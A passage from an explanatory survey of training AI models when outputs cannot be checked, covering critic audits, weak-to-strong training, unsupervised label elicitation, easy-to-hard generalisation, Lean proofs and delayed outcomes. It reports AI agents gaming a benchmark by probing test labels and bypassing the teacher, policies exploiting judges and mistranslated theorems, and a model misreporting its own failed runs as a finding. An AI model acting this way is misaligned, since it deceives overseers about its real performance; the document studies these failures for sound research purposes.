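Next, the developer tests whether the critic can help. The judge and the critic label the same answers separately, and the developer calculates J for each. The table gives an invented example.

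| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 85% | 45% | 0.40 |
| Critic alone | 88% | 23% | 0.65 |
| Judge after reading the critique | 85% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Later in training, solver misleads judge | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |
| Later in training, critic misleads judge | 25% | 10% | 0.15 |

Here the critic is clearly better than the judge, and the judge's verdicts improve after it reads the critique. If the critic's J were also 0.40, improving the critic would be a better use of resources than lengthening the debate.

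A judge could get a high J in the third row by copying a good critic without checking anything itself. The developer should read some of the judge's verdicts to see whether it works through the disputed step. A more direct test is to attach false criticisms to right answers and count how many of those answers the judge rejects. If it rejects most of the answers, a critic trained to win will soon learn to make up false criticisms.

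The developer then limits what the players can do. A limit of 50 to 150 words worked for Kenton and colleagues' critics, but other judges and tasks may need a different one. A proof may need a longer critique than a sum. It is safer to start with a short limit and raise it only while the judge's J holds steady. Letting the solver reply can help a weak judge, and it removes the critic's advantage of having the last word.

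During training, the developer repeats the audit with the current critic and fresh answers from the current policy. The reward can't replace this audit, because it rises when the solver misleads the judge and falls when the critic does, but J may be equally low in both cases. Kenton and colleagues found that how fast the judge got worse seemed to matter more than how good it was at the start, so a steady decline in J is a warning even if J is still well above zero.

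Developers can use the two acceptance rates to decide what to fix. If the judge accepts a growing share of wrong answers, the solver has found a weakness that the critic isn't exposing, and the critic may need more training or more room to explain. If the judge rejects a growing share of right answers, the critic is winning unfairly, and developers can shorten its critiques or let the solver respond.

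## Training on weak labels or none

Rubrics, critics and debates are ways to get better verdicts from the judge. Weak-to-strong training instead takes a weaker model's labels as they are and trains a stronger model on them. Researchers hope the stronger model's own knowledge will lead it to correct answers where the labels are wrong. Some researchers use no weaker model and train a model on labels it has chosen itself.

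### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training at OpenAI in 2023 to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of human supervisors, training it on true labels and then having it label new examples. They trained a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels and scored it by performance gap recovered (PGR).

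"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes experiments in which large models from the GPT-4 family were trained on labels produced by smaller ones. The models were tested on 22 language tasks (such as judging the sentiment of a text), on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. The large models consistently did better than the smaller models that had labelled their training data. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and what GPT-4 achieved when trained on correct labels.

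A student that fits its teacher's labels too closely also learns the teacher's mistakes. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the loss, the number that training pushes down:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the teacher's label + α × mismatch with the student's own best guess

Suppose a small model labels a medical query "routine", while the student assigns an 80% probability to "urgent". In ordinary training α is 0, and the loss is lowest when the student's probability falls to 0%. If α is 0.5, the loss is lowest at 50%, so the small model's label changes the student's prediction less. With this loss, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language tasks.

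The confidence term was less useful elsewhere. The best method for chess was a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling the training data for the next. For reward modelling, the student did better when it was first trained to predict the text of the examples, without labels, but it still fell far short of a model trained on true labels. This is the most discouraging result for training on uncheckable work, because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly for models more capable than people unless researchers improve it.

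### Why a student can beat its teacher

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student model with, for example, 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It proposes that the teacher's labels show the student what the task is, and that the student can then apply knowledge the teacher lacks.

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that a small image-recognition network trained on a weaker teacher's labels can learn to recognise images that the teacher cannot. Each image in their data contains an easy clue to the right label, a hard clue or both, much as a photo of a dog may show its face, its tail or both. The teacher can learn to recognise faces but can only guess when a photo shows just a tail. When a photo shows both, the teacher labels it correctly because of the face. The student can learn both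 clues, so these photos teach it that tails also go with the label "dog", and it can then recognise a dog from the tail alone.

This works only if enough photos show both clues and training stops early enough. The student learns the clues first, but if it keeps training until it matches every label, including the teacher's wrong guesses, its error rises to nearly the teacher's level.

The student's advantage therefore depends on which of the teacher's mistakes it can reproduce. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for students that learn only a linear layer on top of fixed features. They split the teacher's squared error into a part that the student can represent with its features, and so copies, and a part that it can't. In the simplest case,

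student's error = the part of the teacher's error it copies + the error it would make with true labels

The table applies this to two invented teachers.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 10 | 6 |
| Part that the student copies | 2 | 5 |
| Student's error with true labels | 1 | 1 |
| Student's error with this teacher | 3 | 6 |

Teacher B is more accurate, but teacher A produces the better student. A developer choosing among several teachers, such as different models or human experts, may therefore be wrong to pick the most accurate one. Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't always enough to identify which teacher will produce the better student. They construct two situations in which the data and the teachers' labels are identical but the better teacher is different. A developer can tell such cases apart with a few true labels.

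The formula suggests one reason people may be worse teachers than small models. Burns and colleagues point out that very capable models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, which would make people's mistakes easy to copy. The peculiar errors of a small model may be hard for today's large models to copy.

### The role of pre-training

A student can use its own knowledge only if pre-training has supplied it. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified student that has to find one direction in a space of features, which stands for the right concept. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from true labels. If pre-training has already brought it close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels brings it closer:

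squared distance after T steps ≤ sᵀ × starting value + (1 − sᵀ) × floor

Here s is a number slightly below 1, so sᵀ shrinks as training continues and only the floor remains. The floor depends partly on the size of the training steps and partly on the square of the teacher's bias, which is how far its labels push training in a wrong direction on average. Doubling the bias quadruples that part of the floor, and collecting more labels from the same teacher doesn't lower it.

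Yao and colleagues then tested real language models, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different points in pre-training. They trained each version on labels from smaller models in the same family to predict which replies people would find more helpful or harmless. This weak-to-strong training failed for roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia. Later versions outperformed the smaller models, improved and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

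The students also did better when a linear classifier could identify the concept from their internal activations before the weak training began. In one set of runs, how well the classifier could do this explained about 90% of the variation in the students' results. Some of this relationship is expected, because Yao and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it.

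*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student that can also change its features. Pre-training has narrowed the target concept down to a small set of directions, and the weak labels pick out the right one. The student therefore needs far fewer labels than if it had to search every direction, and it keeps its other skills, which ordinary fine-tuning can damage. But the student isn't guaranteed to get closer to the concept than the teacher's error allows, so in this theory it surpasses its teacher mainly by being good at more things.

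An obvious way to reduce the error caused by weak labels is to clean them before training. In *label refinement*, the strong model reads a batch of weakly labelled examples, writes new labels and trains on those instead. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) studied this method in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, assuming that a model answers by inferring which of several hidden concepts a task calls for. Mistakes in the weak labels make some wrong concepts look plausible, so the refined labels are a mixture of right and wrong ones. Under these assumptions, training on either the refined or the original labels fails to produce the right answers, even with unlimited data.

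Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised statistical procedure that reaches the right answers by estimating how the teacher's mistakes distort the labels and undoing the distortion. The data therefore contain enough information to find those answers, at least in their model, but the procedure is impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

### Automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported that copies of Claude had found much better methods than human researchers had. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The teacher model had half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own ideas and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR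 of 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 of computing.

One of their methods, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in the full report, assumes that the teacher is more reliable on some questions than on others. It first has the untrained student compare the two replies. It then estimates the teacher's error rates on examples of that kind and combines the student's and teacher's judgments using Bayes' rule.

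Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that reply A is better, but the teacher picks B. On examples like this one, the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better. The chance that A is better is then

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.67

so the new label still favours A. If the teacher's two rates were 95% and 5%, the chance would fall to 17%, and the label would favour B. The student trains on the new labels, and the method repeats the calculation with the student's improved predictions. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

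The scores for chat may be too high, because the agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked. Some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true label. Others trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer every time. On programming problems, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks.

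Results on new tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method, which they developed only on chat data, reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, it relied heavily on the student's predictions from before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

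Anthropic also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training data, but the gain of 0.5 points was not statistically significant. Sonnet's untrained preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect they would have been stronger if the model had reasoned before choosing. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. It is therefore still unknown how well the method with a PGR of 0.97 works at this scale.

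The agents' search also needed true labels to calculate the PGR. For a task whose outputs cannot be checked, the agents would have to develop a method on other tasks. The results on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 show that such a method may not carry over.

### Labels that fit together

Several of the agents' methods relied on the student's own predictions as well as the teacher's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that uses no teacher, *internal coherence maximization*. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model's predictions, and then trains the model on them.

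The first thing it measures is *mutual predictability*, or how well the model can guess each label from all the others:

mutual predictability = sum over all examples of log P(label, given the example and all the other labelled examples)

With four examples, the sum is about −0.4 if the model gives each label a probability of 90%, and about −2.8 if it gives each one 50%. Labels that follow a concept the model understands are easier to guess, so they score higher. But a set in which every label is "true" is also easy to guess. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

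score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Contradictions are identified by simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The number α sets the weight given to predictability.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
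4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false. Exactly one statement in each pair should be true, which leaves four possible labelings. The table compares three of these with one that breaks the rule.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Contradictions | How well the labels predict one another |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | Yes | Well, because they are all the same |
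| False, true, true, false | None | Badly, because honesty counts as harmless but so does cheating on tests |
| True, false, true, false | None | Less well, because they reverse the usual meaning of "harmless" |
| False, true, false, true | None | Well |

The last set gets the best score, and nobody had to tell the model which statements were true.

With thousands of examples there are too many combinations of labels to try, so the method builds up the labels gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others. If this causes a contradiction, the method considers every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved and chooses the pair with the best score, so a correct new label can replace an older wrong one.

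The method keeps any change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score with probability

e^(change in score / temperature)

The temperature falls during the search, so the method accepts some setbacks early on but hardly any later. Accepting setbacks early helps it escape a bad start. When the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

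They then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared the accuracy with that from other labels.

| Task | Model's own labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
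| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The reference labels are true answers in the first three rows and one person's opinions in the last. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A model trained without human labels did much better than the annotators, and almost as well as a model trained on the true answers.

Label accuracy doesn't fully explain these results. When the researchers randomly changed enough correct labels to match the accuracy of the model's own labels, the results were much worse. The model's mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones because they fit what it has learned about the task.

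The method fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. When the researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun but asked the model only which of two poems was better, its labels were no more accurate than chance. This failure is to be expected, but the same could happen whenever a developer's idea of good work differs from the one the model applies by default.

### A smaller claim in the second version

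The researchers also used the method to train chat assistants, following the usual RLHF recipe but replacing the human labels with the model's own. They compared each assistant with one trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. In the first version of the paper, they claimed that the method beat human supervision, but in the second, for which they used a stronger model, they claim only that it matched human supervision on average.

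| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Reward model, compared with one trained on human labels | Better (75.0% against 72.2%) | Worse on average |
| Assistant, compared with the human-supervised one | Won 60% of direct comparisons | Equal on average, better on chat and safety, worse on mathematics and code |

The experiments differ in other ways, including the amount of data, so the stronger model may not be the only reason for the change. But the second version also compares the two models on the same 5,000 pairs of replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku's own labels gave a slightly better reward model than human labels, while with Claude 4 Sonnet the human labels gave the better one. On two of the hardest test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was right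 66% of the time.

This counts against the expectation that human labels become less useful as models improve. Wen, Ankner and colleagues still expect that to happen once models are far better than people at the tasks. Until then, the method is most attractive when human labels are scarce. With Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 model-labelled pairs was 6% more accurate than one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs.

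In both versions, a reward model from a larger Claude model produced the assistants' final scores. People might have rated the replies differently.

### Three kinds of difficult data

Many sets of labels are internally coherent, and the developer may want only one of them. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that use no labels for the task itself. One was similar to Wen, Ankner and colleagues' method but used less compute, and had the model repeatedly relabel examples after reading its previous labels. Others searched the model's internal activity for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

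Some of the data had a feature that was easy to notice but irrelevant to the prompt. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning when the prompt asked which were true, and sorted online comments by toxicity even when the prompt asked about something else. Labels that divide statements into left-wing and right-wing predict one another just as well as labels that divide them into true and false, so scoring labels by coherence does little to favor the true/false division.

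Another difficulty was unbalanced data. The methods had to spot malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They did badly even with the balanced set, partly because they learned features such as length, and they often did worse with the unbalanced ones. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where the failures developers want to detect may be very rare.

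The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would assign high confidence to its labels for the mathematics and low confidence to its labels for the opinions. Many methods assigned at least as much confidence to the opinion labels as to the mathematics labels, and one labelled every politically liberal answer as correct.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, combining many different classifiers and adding training on easier examples with known labels. Combining classifiers avoided the mistake about political leaning but not the one about toxic comments. No method handled all three difficulties reliably, and a developer without true labels might never notice the failure.

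The tests did not include weak-to-strong training or any method that fine-tunes the whole model, and some of the data were artificial, so the full version of internal coherence training might do better. But its score has the same basic weakness, because it rewards labels for being consistent with each other and contains almost no information about which concept they should match.

### Existing skill and missing skill

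Weak-to-strong training and internal coherence both work by elicitation, so they are useful when a model already has a skill it doesn't show. Claude 4 Sonnet's results suggest a limit to these methods. Wen, Ankner and colleagues think the human labels for mathematics and code were especially good, and such labels can teach a model distinctions it would not have made by itself.

Most experiments also involve skills that people have and write about. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make elicitation look easier than it will be. Their student models were pre-trained on a great deal of expert human work, so they had already been exposed to expert-level answers. A model would have to acquire abilities beyond any person's in some other way, and those abilities may be harder to elicit. The blog posts are a partial exception, since the model was much better than people at recognising the bloggers'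 gender. But the researchers could confirm this only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Elicitation can still be a step towards new skill. If a model can already judge research plans better than people can, a developer could elicit that judgement, use it as the reward and train a policy to write better plans than either the model or people could write before. The policy could exploit any mistakes in the elicited judgement, as it could with any other judge.

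### Specialists who rule answers out

When the model lacks the necessary knowledge, the information has to come from outside. A patient's illness may be too unusual for any one doctor to diagnose, but a cardiologist may be sure that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements.

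Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary label. Usually the specialist says no, which rules out one option.

A model that answers correctly never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. A model that answers wrongly picks it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If q is the share of the model's answers that avoid the ruled-out option, then

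accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If one of four possible diagnoses has been ruled out for each case, a model that avoids the ruled-out diagnosis 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Each such judgement contains less information than a full answer, so the estimate needs more of them:

judgements needed to replace one full answer = 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

The number is about 4 for the model in this example, and 71 for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they estimated how accurately a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The estimate from full answers was 21.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The estimate from fifteen times as many ruled-out options was 26.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Combining the two kinds of label gave an estimate of 22.6%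 with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which is slightly more precise than using full answers alone.

The researchers simulated the specialists in these experiments, using the known answers to work out what perfectly reliable specialists would have said. Real specialists may have overlapping fields, or may wrongly rule out an unusual case of a disease they know well.

Yin and colleagues also used the ruled-out options to improve AI systems without training a model's parameters. A program searched for better ways to prompt a model several times and combine its replies, and it kept those whose answers most often avoided the ruled-out options. On science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts, the workflows it found beat ones that people had designed. Since the model itself didn't change, the gains came from making better use of the skill it already had.

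The same judgements could in principle serve as a reward. If the policy receives a reward of 1 for any answer that the specialist hasn't ruled out, right answers are always rewarded and wrong ones are rewarded with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). J, the difference between the two rates, is 1/(K − 1), or 0.33 with four options. That is enough for training to favour right answers, but only if a newly chosen specialist judges the question each time it comes up. If training reuses one specialist's verdict, any wrong answer that specialist didn't rule out will receive the full reward every time.

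The method needs a list of possible answers and, for each answer, a specialist who can recognise it. It can therefore combine knowledge divided among many people, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put into this form. When an online service breaks down, for example, the engineers for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs. Such a list seems harder to draw up for a business strategy or a research plan.

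## Training on substitute tasks that can be checked

A developer who can't reliably grade a model's outputs on one task can train it on another task where grading is reliable, and hope that the skill carries over. To train a model that plans medical research, for example, the developer could use simpler studies, the parts of a plan that a program can test, old studies whose results are known, or mathematics and code. The grading may then be nearly perfect, but the model can still learn something that doesn't help with the real task.

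### Easier tasks of the same kind

People can often check the easy cases of a task even when they cannot check the hard ones. Training on the easy cases and relying on the skill to carry over to the hard ones is known as *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to the evaluator as well as the policy. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The training data included solutions to the easy problems but only the questions for the hard ones. They trained the evaluator to mark each step of solutions to easy problems, then used it to score attempts at hard problems.

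Grading individual steps makes it plausible that training on easy problems will carry over to hard ones. A hard problem may take fifteen steps and an easy one four, but a step such as expanding a bracket looks much the same in both.

When used to choose among many attempts, the evaluator had a larger advantage over a simple majority vote on hard problems than on easy ones. Sun and colleagues also trained an evaluator on introductory programming problems and tested it on harder ones. A 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with its most probable answer, and 10.7% when the evaluator picked the best of 16 attempts.

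Reinforcement learning gave weaker results. The best runs raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score on a 500-problem test from 28.8% (144 problems) to 34.0% (170 problems).

| Training | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Hard problems solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 105 | 39 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding final answers | 121 | 40 |
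| Or on easy problems, with the evaluator (DPO) | 128 | 42 |
| Or on all problems, with the evaluator (DPO) | 118 | 28 |
| Or on all problems, with the evaluator (PPO) | 128 | 42 |

The best policies solved 26 more problems than the starting model, but only three of these were hard. One of the two best runs never used a hard problem in training, and adding hard problems to that run made the policy worse at them. With a different set of example solutions, reinforcement learning raised the number of hard problems solved from 32 to 39, but a run on easy problems alone reached 37. The experiment shows that an evaluator trained on easy problems can pick out good solutions to hard ones, but it gives little evidence that training on the evaluator's scores for hard problems teaches a policy to solve them.

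Policies trained on easy data can do nearly as well on hard tasks as policies trained on hard data. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured this with a relative of PGR:

supervision gap recovered = (score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training)

On four sets of questions, including school science and mathematics, training on easy questions usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement on a hard test that training on hard questions gave. For example, if a model scores 50% on the hard test without training and 60% after training on hard questions, it would usually score between 57% and 60% after training on easy ones. Easy data can even be the better choice, because people can label more of it for the same money, with fewer mistakes. However, Hase and colleagues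 found that the benefit may shrink when the test is much harder than the training data.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, studied this distance more closely. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

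Kordi and colleagues used models' recorded answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty on a shared scale. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance. The researchers sorted each of six sets of questions into ten groups of increasing difficulty and trained a model on one group at a time. The skill carried over best to neighbouring groups and less to more distant ones, and some models did worse on distant groups than before training.

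These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the untrained one. If training on hard questions adds little, easy training can recover most of that gain and still help little. Kordi and colleagues also trained only by imitation, and some of their groups were small, with about 132 questions in each group from the 1,324-question mathematics set.

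They also found that people are poor judges of which problems are hard for models. The number of steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. Tasks that people find easy may therefore include some that are hard for the model, and training on these could help it with other hard tasks. But the developer can't tell how far the uncheckable tasks are from the training data.

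Experiments with puzzles and games, where difficulty is easy to set, show that training can carry over to harder problems, though performance can drop as difficulty rises. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes a small model that learned to solve Rubik's Cubes scrambled with three turns and could then solve some scrambled with four or five. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), models did worse as the researchers added boxes to the puzzle Sokoban or mines to MineSweeper. A training method that encourages exploration still outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning, by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper at the hardest settings.

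The main weakness of easy-to-hard training is that two rules may give the same results on every easy task. Suppose a developer trains an evaluator on students' research plans, and every plan that looks careful is also sound. The evaluator could learn to reward either soundness or the appearance of care, and its marks on these plans would be perfect in either case. The two rules would give different marks only on harder plans, where a policy can write something that looks careful but isn't sound, and nobody has labels for those plans. In stress tests that included training on easier examples, Canavan and colleagues found no method that handled all their difficult data.

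### Restating the task so that a program can check it

A developer can sometimes rewrite a task so that a program can check the output. In mathematics, a person or a model translates a theorem from prose into the proof language Lean. The policy then writes a proof in Lean and earns the full reward if a program accepts it. Since nobody has to follow the argument, the policy can write proofs too long or strange for any mathematician to referee. Models trained to grade informal proofs, such as DeepSeek's, don't need the translation, but they can misjudge a proof.

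The main weakness is that the translation into Lean can be wrong. Suppose a developer wants the policy to determine whether the cubes of two positive whole numbers can add up to a third cube. They can't, and proving this is difficult. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the translator leaves out the word "positive". The policy can then prove the translated statement that such cubes exist, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean accepts the proof, and the policy gets the full reward even though its answer to the original question is wrong.

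This loophole, like a wrong answer key, is present every time the question comes up, and it is usually much easier to find than the intended proof. A developer can have two people translate the theorem separately and ask for a proof in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. This would catch the missing word unless both translators left it out.

About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release (roughly 325 of 722) came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Leech and colleagues' figure of 42% counts results instead of papers. Someone still needs to check the whole argument in each of the 400 or so papers without such code.

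OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. Lean is very good at catching a wrong sign in the middle of a proof, because the next step no longer follows, but it can't catch one in the theorem's statement if the altered statement is provable. It also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or worth proving, and deciding that is a large part of what people mean by judgement in mathematics.

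In most other fields, a developer can restate only part of the task in a form that can be checked. A program can confirm that every case cited in a legal brief exists and that every quotation matches its source, but not that the argument would persuade a court. Rewarding a policy only for accurate citations does not encourage better arguments, and the policy might get the highest reward by citing many cases that are easy to cite accurately but hardly matter. Incomplete rubrics cause a similar problem, except that here the program makes no mistakes in applying the criteria.

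### Outcomes that arrive later

Some answers that can't be checked today can be checked later, such as a forecast of next year's inflation. A developer doesn't have to wait a year to train on such questions, because the model can forecast past events instead. These events must have happened after the model's pre-training data ended, and the model must see only information from before they happened.

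The policy states a probability p that an event will happen. A common reward is

reward = −(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance of the event is q, the average reward is

average reward = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term comes from randomness in the outcome, which no forecaster can avoid. The first term is zero only when the forecast p equals the true chance q, so the policy does best by stating the true chance. If that chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores −0.21 on average, and an overconfident forecast of 95% scores about −0.27.

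The reward for a single event can still favor the worse forecast. In this example, the overconfident forecast earns more whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. These errors average out over many unrelated events, much as a judge's random mistakes do, so this kind of training needs many questions.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events. The training used about 110,000 questions, some from prediction markets and most written by a machine. Afterward, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of o1, a much larger OpenAI model that was then among the best. Its probabilities also matched the actual frequency of events more closely than o1's did.

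Training on outcomes avoids the mistakes of a panel of experts because the reward depends on what actually happens. A model that forecasts better than every expert therefore earns a higher reward for doing so. In principle, this could take a model beyond human performance in fields where people can't recognise a better answer. For Bridgewater's tasks, investment returns could be used as the reward.

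Delayed outcomes such as citations can also be used to train research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on about 700,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, to predict which paper had more citations. The judge then provided the reward for training a policy to propose research ideas.

The judge's training is more trustworthy than the policy's because the judge's predictions about real papers can be checked against citations. Nobody has carried out the policy's new ideas, so they have no citations, and their reward is only the judge's prediction. The policy can therefore learn to write fashionable proposals that the judge overrates. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since famous authors and popular subjects attract them too. Pairing papers by field and date removes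 some of these influences but not the author's reputation.

For advice and strategy, the main weakness of delayed outcomes is that they are known only for the choice someone actually made. Suppose a company's records show that it opened a shop in Leeds and the shop made money. These records can't be used to score a policy that recommends Manchester, because nobody knows how a shop there would have done. A policy that recommends Leeds would get a good reward even if Manchester had been the better choice. Training on such records can teach a policy to predict the results of familiar decisions, but is less suited to teaching it to make better decisions.

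The answers to old questions can also leak. A news article updated after the event may reveal the result, and a newer model's pre-training data may include reports of the event. The supply of usable past questions therefore shrinks each time developers extend the pre-training data to a later date. Questions that take decades to resolve, such as whether a diet prevents heart disease, provide hardly any training data.

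### General skill from mathematics and code

Developers can also train a model on mathematics and code, where checkable problems are plentiful, and hope that it becomes more capable in general. A model that has learned to plan a long program and notice its own mistakes might also plan a better research project. The main weakness is that this training doesn't reward good open-ended work, so a habit that is harmless in mathematics may do damage elsewhere without affecting the reward.

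Researchers have disagreed about how far training on checkable tasks will carry over to other work. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan what would happen if training on games, code and simulations began to carry over to areas where data is harder to collect. Narayanan expected that models would often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which would limit the speed of progress. But he agreed that people should watch for strong carry-over from games to open-ended work.

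A small experiment gives reason to doubt that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports results for Qwen models trained on 802 simple tasks, such as planning a short sequence of steps. Nearly every training method improved the models on harder tasks of the same form, but the models gained almost nothing or got worse when a task presented the same procedure in a different form. Carrying skills over from programming exercises to business strategy may be harder still, because the two differ in far more than form. However, the largest developers train on vastly more problems of many more kinds, so their models may learn skills that are less tied to one form.

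*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the latest models by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

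In one of the hard-to-score tasks, models designed a new test for AI models, and METR's researchers graded the designs. A year earlier, the best designs were "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, though a design might meet a minimum standard without being worth using. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters especially for training, because a model judge does the same kind of work.

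The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and its graders used the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

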